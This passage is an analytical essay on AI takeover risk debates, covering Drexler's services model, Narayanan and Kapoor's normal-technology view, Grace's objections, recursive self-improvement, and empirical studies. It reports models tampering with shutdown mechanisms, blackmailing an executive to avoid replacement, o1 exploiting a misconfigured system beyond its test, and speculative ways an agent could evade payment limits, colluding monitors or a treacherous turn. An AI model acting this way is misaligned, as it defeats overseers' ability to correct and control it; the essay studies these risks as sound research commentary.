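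Yudkowsky also thought that displaying the answer was harder than it sounded. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence and says that the resulting protein cures cancer, the researchers can't check this by reading the sequence. They have to trust the answer or test it without understanding it. If they demand an explanation that people find convincing, the machine starts to choose its words for their effect on people. He took up a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells the patient that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

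The example depends on how the machine scores its answers. These are two different instructions:

- Choose the plan with the best expected result if the user carries it out.
- Choose the message with the best expected result once the user has read it.

Only the second rewards manipulation, and Karnofsky had proposed something close to the first. Yudkowsky's point about the DNA sequence still applies, because an honest machine can give advice that nobody can check. A human who approves every recommendation without understanding it provides very little protection.

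Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software's natural role is to advise people. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in millionths of a second. People notice the software they interact with, but most code acts on its own because asking a human is slow and often adds nothing.

### Drexler's many small services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a different way to do without a powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that people discussing superintelligence had applied an idealised model of a human decision-maker to machines. He proposed thinking about services instead. One system translates, another designs circuits, another checks the designs for faults, and together they can do everything people expect from AGI. No single system needs the whole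 range of abilities or a plan for the world.

Drexler argues that instrumental goals arise mainly from final goals that are indefinite in scope and concern the indefinite future. An AI service has a definite task, a limited budget and a deadline. A translation service that tried to acquire more computers or prevent its own replacement would translate more slowly. He supports this argument with the orthogonality thesis, since if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a highly intelligent system can serve a small goal. Broad knowledge doesn't change that, because a good translator has to know a great deal about the world but doesn't need wider ambitions.

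On this model, recursive self-improvement would happen across a whole research and development system, with people setting the tasks, and no machine would have to rewrite itself. Some of the services design, train and test better services, so AI could speed up AI research until progress became very fast. Drexler concludes that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than the services and would offer nothing extra. He expects competition to push people into handing over quick tactical decisions, in markets and on battlefields. But he thinks they have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is time to evaluate advice.

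Drexler does not claim that this would make AI harmless. He says that people will want some systems that plan and act in the world, and he lists bad actors and disruptive applications among the dangers of services. Human organisations that use bounded services might pursue resources and influence as aggressively as any imagined machine. Competition might also favour advice that appeals to users for bad reasons. He calls for more study of the conditions that would make a collection of services begin to behave like an agent.

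Both sides can find support in what companies have built since. Large language models turned out to be single systems that translate, program and discuss medical symptoms, which makes them less like a collection of specialised services than Drexler suggested. For their first few years they mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky would have predicted. Calculating is different from acting, but turning such a model into an agent took little more than a program that carries out its suggestions and reports back the results, and companies had commercial reasons to write one.

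Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, adds that the models that are better at translation and sonnets are also better at things an agent needs to do, such as completing long tasks and understanding its own situation. He cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a wide range of tests. This makes it harder to believe that AI will become brilliant at research but stay hopeless at planning. It doesn't refute Pinker, though, because an AI could be able to pursue a goal for a week without having any goals of its own.

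### What happens when researchers test for aims

LeCun's claim that builders choose what a machine pursues is truer of the machines he would like to build than of the ones companies sell. Nobody writes down the objectives of a large language model. Developers train it to continue text written by people, who fear death and scheme for promotion, and then reward it for pleasing answers and finished tasks. They have to test it to find out what it has learned to pursue.

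In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) ran a test that closely resembles the coffee example. They gave 13 models some simple mathematics problems on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. The models could tamper with the shutdown mechanism, and across more than 100,000 trials, several sometimes did so and carried on with the problems. Some tampered even when explicitly instructed not to, in one case 97% of the time.

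But the rates of resistance varied greatly with the model and the wording. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked into the same behaviour in 2025 and suspected that the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction mattered more. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. So the models probably had no general aim of staying on, though without that instruction they did remove an obstacle to an assigned task, which is all that the coffee robot does.

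Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models by having each manage email for a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Both studies came before the incidents of 2026, when agents under test broke into real computer systems.

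In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise research of this kind and compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", admirers concluded she had invented a word. She might just as well have been naming the water and then the bird. Another chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to produce sentences until his trainer studied the videotapes and found he was largely copying his teachers.

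Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming by AI. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, and describe a model's output in words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a theory of what those words would mean for a machine. Summerfield and colleagues want experiments that could show the absence of scheming as well as its presence. They do not say scheming is impossible or that nobody should look for it.

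Their criticism applies to the blackmail result. A language model is trained on many stories, and a threatened employee who discovers the boss's affair is an obvious set-up for blackmail. The model may have continued the plot without any interest in its own survival. But in the same study, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55% of the trials in which it stated that it believed the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If it were merely completing a story, this difference should have been smaller. However, a model's statements about its beliefs are weak evidence, and the experiment did not control those beliefs directly. The experiment shows that some models can behave as if they had an instrumental goal, but it gives much less evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work.

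### Whether larger models fail more coherently

A system could have the wrong goal and still be too erratic to pursue it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same when the model tries a task many times, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

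incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two kitchen scales weigh a 100-gram block. The first always reads 103, so its bias is 3 and its variance and incoherence are both 0. The second reads 97 half the time and 103 half the time, so its average is correct, but its variance is 9, which gives an incoherence of 1. Both have a squared error of 9, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction. A machine steadily pursuing the wrong goal would resemble the first scale.

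Hägele and colleagues tested leading models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. On every task, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often at least as incoherent as smaller models. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a hostile plan.

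This is the best experimental support for the sceptics' view of aims, because catastrophe through instrumental goals requires a machine that pursues the same thing for a long time. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the total error shrinks. If bias² falls from 4 to 0.25 and variance falls from 4 to 1, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, yet the total error drops from 8 to 1.25. Most of the tasks also had correct answers, and making the same mistake consistently on a chemistry question, for example, doesn't show that a system has an aim. Combining several attempts reduced the incoherence, and engineers who want a more reliable product can do the same, so this limit may not last.

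### Bengio's plan to build a machine without aims

Bengio accepts the argument from instrumental goals but still thinks people could build a very capable AI with no aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect current methods to keep producing agents, because training a system to imitate and please people can teach it human goals, including self-preservation. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it.

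An AI of this kind would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug is safe, the AI would weigh all the plausible theories and might answer that the chance of serious harm is 8%. It would treat what people write as evidence to explain. If it read "vaccines are dangerous", it would learn that somebody wrote those words, perhaps out of fear or for money, but would not learn to repeat them.

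The design tries to remove the conditions that the coffee robot needed. Scientist AI would have no goal about the world that carries over from one question to the next, and it could affect the world only through its answers. Bengio and colleagues also argue that it would get safer with more computing power. For a given question, body of data and set of starting assumptions, probability theory allows only one correct answer. The closer the system comes to that answer, the less room it has to choose a different one for the effect it would have on the reader. Today's agents would not necessarily get safer with more computing power, because a more capable agent may simply find better ways to get what it was rewarded for.

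Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody yet knows whether it could be as useful as agents. One proposed use is as a guardrail. An agent would submit each action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it causes harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate were too high. This would keep some of the benefits of agents, but it depends on good estimates in unfamiliar situations and on the owner leaving the guardrail in place. Someone could instead repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, and have another program carry out each answer. Together, the two programs would form an agent pursuing that person's goal, even though Scientist AI would still have no aims of its own.

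## The view that the limits lie outside the machine

An agent put together in this way would still need somebody to give it access to a bank account, a hospital's records or a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the safety in AI lies in that dependence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to matter on that scale. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than a separate species that decides its own future. They think keeping it under control requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs.

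Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities improve fast, and their thesis does not predict that AI will hit a technical wall. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that one weak product was not evidence for their view, just as a breakthrough the next day would not be evidence against it. Many of the limits on AI's power, they write, "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that taught itself to get full marks in a law exam would still need a licence to appear in court.

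This supports the persistence premise differently from Mueller's appeal to physics, but the words "and should be" make the claim partly a recommendation. No one can change a physical limit such as the speed of light, but a parliament could change the law next year to let software appear in court.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the study of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell illustrates their terms with legal research. Creating a better language model is invention, building a research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In World Bank conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, using software as the example.

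| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

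Narayanan and Kapoor worry that more research at the methods stage may not produce more new ideas. They note that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades before these became the basis of nearly all work in the field. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas had more trouble gaining recognition in fields that published more papers.

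Turning a method into a product takes longest where practice is dangerous. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess in hours through the same kind of self-play. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive on harder roads and collect better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough to run in traffic. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay by Second Thoughts, draws out the general claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

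Caution also slows early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The company Epic sold hospitals a more ambitious tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

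Adaptation is the slowest stage. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described what happened when electricity reached factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners gained little when they first replaced the engine with an electric generator. The gains came when they supplied power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the assembly line, which also meant changing how they hired and trained workers. The whole process took 40 years. Narayanan thinks AI will need a similar reorganisation of work, and that as of July 2026 it had not really begun, even among programmers, who took up AI early.

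### How fast AI is spreading

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as the essay, describes a much faster future in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. Alexander, who co-wrote it, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious ones. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay millions and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just opens it, often without telling the hospital.

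He cites surveys to support this. In one, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Among programmers surveyed, 62% already used AI to write code, and among government employees, 51% used it daily or several times a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show that they use it. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, had been out for almost a year when fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and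 0.875 percentage points, which implies that the hours spent with it became about 25% more productive.

The wording of a survey can greatly change its results. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey which found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. This is so far below Alexander's 76% that the two surveys must have measured different things, so neither figure alone shows how far doctors rely on AI.

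Growth in users is just as easy to misread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it added only about another 100 million over the following year, so growth fell from some 50 million users a month to about 8 million. They think the early users were curious people trying something famous. They published this comparison in September 2025, but it stops well before then, and Alexander notes that spending on AI was also growing at a historically fast rate. That suggests continued use, since people rarely keep paying for something they don't use.

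Heavy use doesn't guarantee results either. Alexander mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower, and jokes that if a harmful product spreads this fast, a good one will spread even faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect results to lag behind use, because AI often speeds up a step that was not holding the work back. If lawyers on both sides of a case draft motions twice as fast, they may file twice as many, which gives the judge more to read. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is radiology, where Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

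Most of these figures come from 2023 to 2025, so they are a poor guide to how much people use AI in late 2026. They support Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy, where the hours an average worker spends with AI matter more than how many people have tried it. They are less useful for judging danger, because a single use can have large consequences. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, several news outlets suspected that officials had taken the formula from a chatbot, since popular models produced the same odd calculation. The government denied it. If the suspicion was right, a few minutes of chatbot use affected world trade, and no survey of working hours would have detected it.

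### Why capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about superintelligence are wrong to focus on intelligence. Like Kelly, they deny that intelligence fits on a single scale, and they add that its effect on the world depends on power. Like Chollet, who credited civilisation rather than better brains, they think people gained their present power by making tools, and they consider AI one of those tools.

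Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that biology fixes human ability at a level machines will overtake. They argue that better AI also makes people more capable, so the fair comparison is between AI and trained people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan accepts that computers beat everyone at chess, where speed of calculation decides the game, but thinks most tasks are not like chess. He and Kapoor expect skilled people to keep up with AI at forecasting and persuasion, for example.

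Alexander answers the point about scales with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size could mean height, weight or volume, and nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a man, yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. This is a good reply to anyone who calls superintelligence meaningless, but it doesn't address the distinction between capability and power. A jumbo jet with no fuel or runway is still larger than a person but can't fly, and a machine could likewise be more capable than a person without being more powerful.

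The argument about tools is weakened by the fact that a tool adds to a person's ability only while the person contributes something. Someone who relays a computer's chess moves will play brilliantly, but the computer is choosing the moves. If AI learns to use all the other tools as well, a person with AI could be as capable as AI alone and still have nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift towards telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. People's power would then come from their authority to stop the machine, whether or not they were better at the work, so it would depend on that authority being real.

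### Control that does not depend on the machine's values

Most researchers who worry about superintelligence want to solve alignment, which means giving AI the aims its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without alignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Besides having a person approve every action, *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and formal verification as ways to control AI.

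A company that uses an AI agent to pay its bills can limit the agent with measures that don't require it to be honest or to care about the company. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs, so it might be able to pay known suppliers up to £500 but not add new ones. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the daily total jumps to ten times the usual amount. A fail-safe keeps the money where it is if the program crashes. Auditors test the agent before the company starts using it and at intervals afterwards, while monitoring alerts a person when the agent does something odd. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a piece of software, such as the program that enforces the £500 limit, always does what its specification requires.

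Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same thinking to misuse. A model that writes a polite email asking someone to confirm an account number lacks the information to distinguish a bank from a thief. Access to the sender's private data would help, but it would break the principle of least privilege and create something new to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve spam filters and browser warnings, which stop the fraud where it happens. They still consider alignment useful for making chatbots less offensive and deterring casual troublemakers.

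They also expect institutions to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail early. Alexander replies that in July 2025 Grok, the AI built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update added an instruction to avoid political correctness. X briefly took it offline, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

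Alexander agrees that control is useful while AI is close to the human level, because it gives people more time. He doubts that it would work against something much cleverer, and cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you if Israel's intelligence service wants your data. Spy agencies, which face opponents of that kind, use locks but also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment. A sufficiently clever payment agent might split a large theft into hundreds of £400 payments, or talk a clerk into raising the limit. If another AI does the monitoring, the two might cooperate, as American and Chinese systems do in the worse ending of *AI 2027*.

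Alexander accepts that such controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed unimpressive and had little independence. Narayanan and Kapoor start their safety argument from the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Their thesis predicts no technical barrier in the near future, but their confidence in control assumes that AI will never be as far above people as Alexander expects. The list of safeguards is persuasive for the agents a company might buy today, but it doesn't show that the same safeguards would control a machine that outperformed thousands of experts.

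### Harm that needs no broad adoption

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor separate two arguments that readers often treat as one. Slow diffusion is their reason for expecting gradual economic change, and control is their main reason for expecting safety. They say a person can consistently accept one argument and doubt the other, so evidence of slow adoption in offices does not by itself show that AI is safe.

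Slow adoption does help with some dangers. Humanity would lose its influence in the gradual way that Sienicki and Sienicki describe only if many institutions handed over their decisions to AI. If each takes decades to reorganise, people have more time to notice and object. A slow change can still be profound, though. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

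Slow diffusion offers much less protection against misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon needs access to only one capable system, and companies can release a new capability to everyone at once. The people defending against the weapon may be slower. A water company that takes ten years to replace its software, for example, is an easy target. Narayanan and Kapoor see this problem, and want governments to encourage diffusion and invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies because they think this would make the shocks more sudden. Alexander doubts that wider access would help a government respond. He asks whether it is easier to enforce sanctions through a few large banks or through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

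The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their newest models as soon as they can. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but any argument that AI cannot threaten humanity is seriously incomplete without that analysis.

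Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while developers are building it. But the agents that broke into real computer systems in 2026 did so during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with a route to the internet is a badly controlled deployment. Even so, a single company can start such a deployment in an afternoon, without going through the slow institutions that their argument relies on.

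They also give loss of control less weight because they consider it speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled it out. They say the risk of nuclear war is different because no measurement will reveal in advance what leaders will do. Alexander thinks this distinction doesn't hold, since forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. He also recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative because it depended on assumptions that nobody had yet proved. The asteroid example also supports his view, because astronomers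 took a 2% chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

### The exception for self-improving AI

Alexander disagrees with the essay mainly about recursive self-improvement. He expects it to begin within two to ten years of his reply and to produce AI that makes most of the other arguments irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it in the essay, where they expected AI to take over more of AI research gradually, without a single breakthrough. Alexander doesn't dispute that the change could be gradual, but he argues that it could still be dangerously steep. He compares it to the slope of Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but skiing down would be dangerous.

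In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they said so little about self-improvement because they do not think it will lead to superintelligence. They argue that a better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

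Alexander's strongest objection here is that an AI might change external limits by influencing people. It cannot change a regulator by rewriting its own code, but it might do so by advising the minister or drafting the new rules. He expects AI companies to use superintelligence this way, to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape.

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a fifth author. Kokotajlo and his co-authors still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual economic growth. An abstract of the statement lists their shared ground, including that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also wanted independent audits, and governments able to track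 the technology and prevent unmonitored self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor could easily agree that alignment is unsolved, since their plan never relied on it. Their position on self-improvement suggests that they did not rule out that it could matter, since they would otherwise have had little reason to ask governments to prevent it from happening in secret.

Speaking in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. In the guide, he and Kapoor had put this exception in a footnote and said that their reasoning held even if AI improved itself. The difference may be one of emphasis, because the guide did include the exception, and Narayanan also said in Seoul that he was not losing sleep over self-improvement. He argued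 that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

That is a claim about jobs, and it could be true even if self-improvement made AI much harder to control. In the essay, he and Kapoor had already declined to say what would follow the advanced but controllable AI they describe. They compared themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not usefully have planned for electricity. Alexander guesses from this that they have 50 to 100 years in mind. If recursive self-improvement came sooner, their framework would offer the least guidance just when the best-known route to catastrophe became possible.

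## The view that capable AI will get past the limits

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expect AI to get past its limits. They accept that many of the limits are real, including the laws of physics and a new machine's dependence on people for electricity and repairs, but they don't think these would save anyone. In their view, a machine could defeat humanity without being all-powerful, as long as it was better than humanity at whatever decides the contest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth.

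### Why being better than people might be enough

Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain why he can predict that a superintelligence would win against humanity without predicting how. Anyone can predict that a leading chess program will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves. The program does not play perfectly, because chess has far too many positions for any computer to work through. But complexity theory limits both players, and the amateur still loses. On this view, a sceptic who asks exactly how a superintelligence would win is asking for details that the prediction does not require.

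The comparison with chess leaves out the starting position. Chess players begin with equal forces, whereas humanity would begin with nearly all the money, weapons, land and legal authority. A chess program that starts without its queen and both rooks will usually lose to a decent club player. The outcome in the real world would depend on how far an AI's greater skill could make up for its smaller resources, which can't be inferred from chess.

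Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to acquire what it lacks. A capable planner treats an obstacle as a problem to solve, and companies train AI to be good at solving problems. An AI without hands can pay people to do physical work, using money it has earned or stolen. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. Because of a fault in the test, the program had never started, so the task was impossible as set. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

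A planner also needs only one of its attempts to work. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will let at least one of 300 through about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 is roughly 0.95. This assumes the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences. In practice, the first few failures might alert people, who could repair the safeguard or switch off the machine. Bostrom replies that a clever enough machine would foresee this and behave well until it expected to succeed, which he calls a treacherous turn. That requires a machine with a lasting goal and the ability to hide it, so this part of the argument is only as strong as the case that AI will have such goals.

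### The advantages of a digital mind

A machine could also have advantages that even the cleverest person lacks. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve. AI can take in and produce information much faster than people, and today's language models can already read several books in seconds. More computing power can speed up its thinking or let it follow many lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. An AI can also move to a better computer, perhaps while it is still running.

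The other two advantages come from copying. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second one takes just as long, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained AI together with everything it remembers. The copies can also share what they learn. If one of a thousand identical systems learns to repair a certain pump, the others can receive a recording of the repair, or even the resulting changes to its network.

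Falling costs would allow more copies to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software together cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best models stopped improving.

These advantages have drawbacks. A thousand copies of a system share its blind spots, so they are less useful than a thousand different experts for catching one another's mistakes. Genewein and colleagues note that computing with continuous physical signals, as brains partly do, could in principle use less energy. They also cite Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist who argues that people think in deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form them.

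Amodei bases his warnings on these advantages of speed and number. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a country of 50 million people suddenly appearing, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think many times faster than everyone else. Physics and slow experiments would hold this country back, as he had argued in his earlier essay, but any sensible government would still consider it a grave threat. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think such systems would inevitably seek power, but he thinks training is unpredictable enough that some might. He also worries that people could use them to make biological weapons or establish a dictatorship.

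### Grace's objection that intelligence may not win

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, doubts that a smarter machine would overpower people so easily. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and from institutions that help strangers cooperate.

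Chollet had used a similar point to argue that intelligence could not explode. Grace uses it to show that people compare a new machine with the wrong thing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore not produce new weapons by itself. Expecting it to do so confuses what one mind can do with what a society can do, an error of a factor of about a hundred thousand.

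Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power within a society. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and an AI would begin with none of them. Companies would sell its work and keep the proceeds. Even for an AI with strange goals, taking over the world might be a poor way to achieve them, because it would be extremely difficult and take vast resources. Almost nobody tries to rule the universe, even though ruling it would make nearly all of their goals easier to achieve.

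The best reply to the argument about the Manhattan Project is that AI can be copied. A hundred thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do a million person-years of thinking a year, more than the whole project took. But much of the project's labour went into building and running factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking does not do that work. The reply is therefore stronger for designing something than for making it.

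One objection to the evidence about clever people is that human brains are all very similar. Grace anticipates this and replies that people differ greatly in performance. In chess, about 2,000 Elo rating points separate the best and worst players, and programs took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion. This weakens the idea that a machine must quickly surpass everyone once it reaches the human level. But chess programs kept improving after 1997, and no human champion now has a chance against them.

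Grace also tests the standard argument by substituting corporations for AI. Corporations pursue goals, do things no individual could do, and want more money and influence, but few people expect them to exterminate humanity. Critics answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Copies of a machine might do none of these things. Grace accepts that human staff may be what restrains a corporation, but she wants people who make the argument about AI to state such assumptions.

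She expects AI to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, which would help it turn intelligence into power. She thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over, but that people would have time to learn to deal with attempts to seize power if AI did only a small share of the world's thinking for several decades. Much of her disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how quickly the amount and quality of AI thinking will grow.

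### When improvement feeds itself

Recursive self-improvement could make that growth very fast. It would work first on internal limits, because inventing false facts or losing track of a long plan is a research problem, and an AI that can do AI research can work on it. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

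While people do all the research, the effort depends on how many of them there are. Once AI does much of it, the effort rises with the AI's ability. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But progress depends on the ratio of effort to difficulty, so it would slow down if the difficulty rose faster than the effort.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would speed up by itself. They measure the efficiency of AI software by how little computing it needs to train a model of a given ability, so doubling the efficiency halves the computing. More efficient software affects research directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones either easier or harder to find. It also has an indirect effect, because it gives researchers more capable AI to help them. The strength of the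 feedback, F, is the sum of the two:

F = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of capability on research)

Each effect is measured as a percentage response, so if F is 0.5, software that is 1% more efficient raises the amount of improvement made each year by 0.5%. When F is greater than 1, progress would speed up even if nobody hired more researchers or bought more chips. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that F stays constant.

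| F | Months taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Progress keeps speeding up |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No real machine could do this, so F would have to fall at some point. People disagree about how capable AI would be by then.

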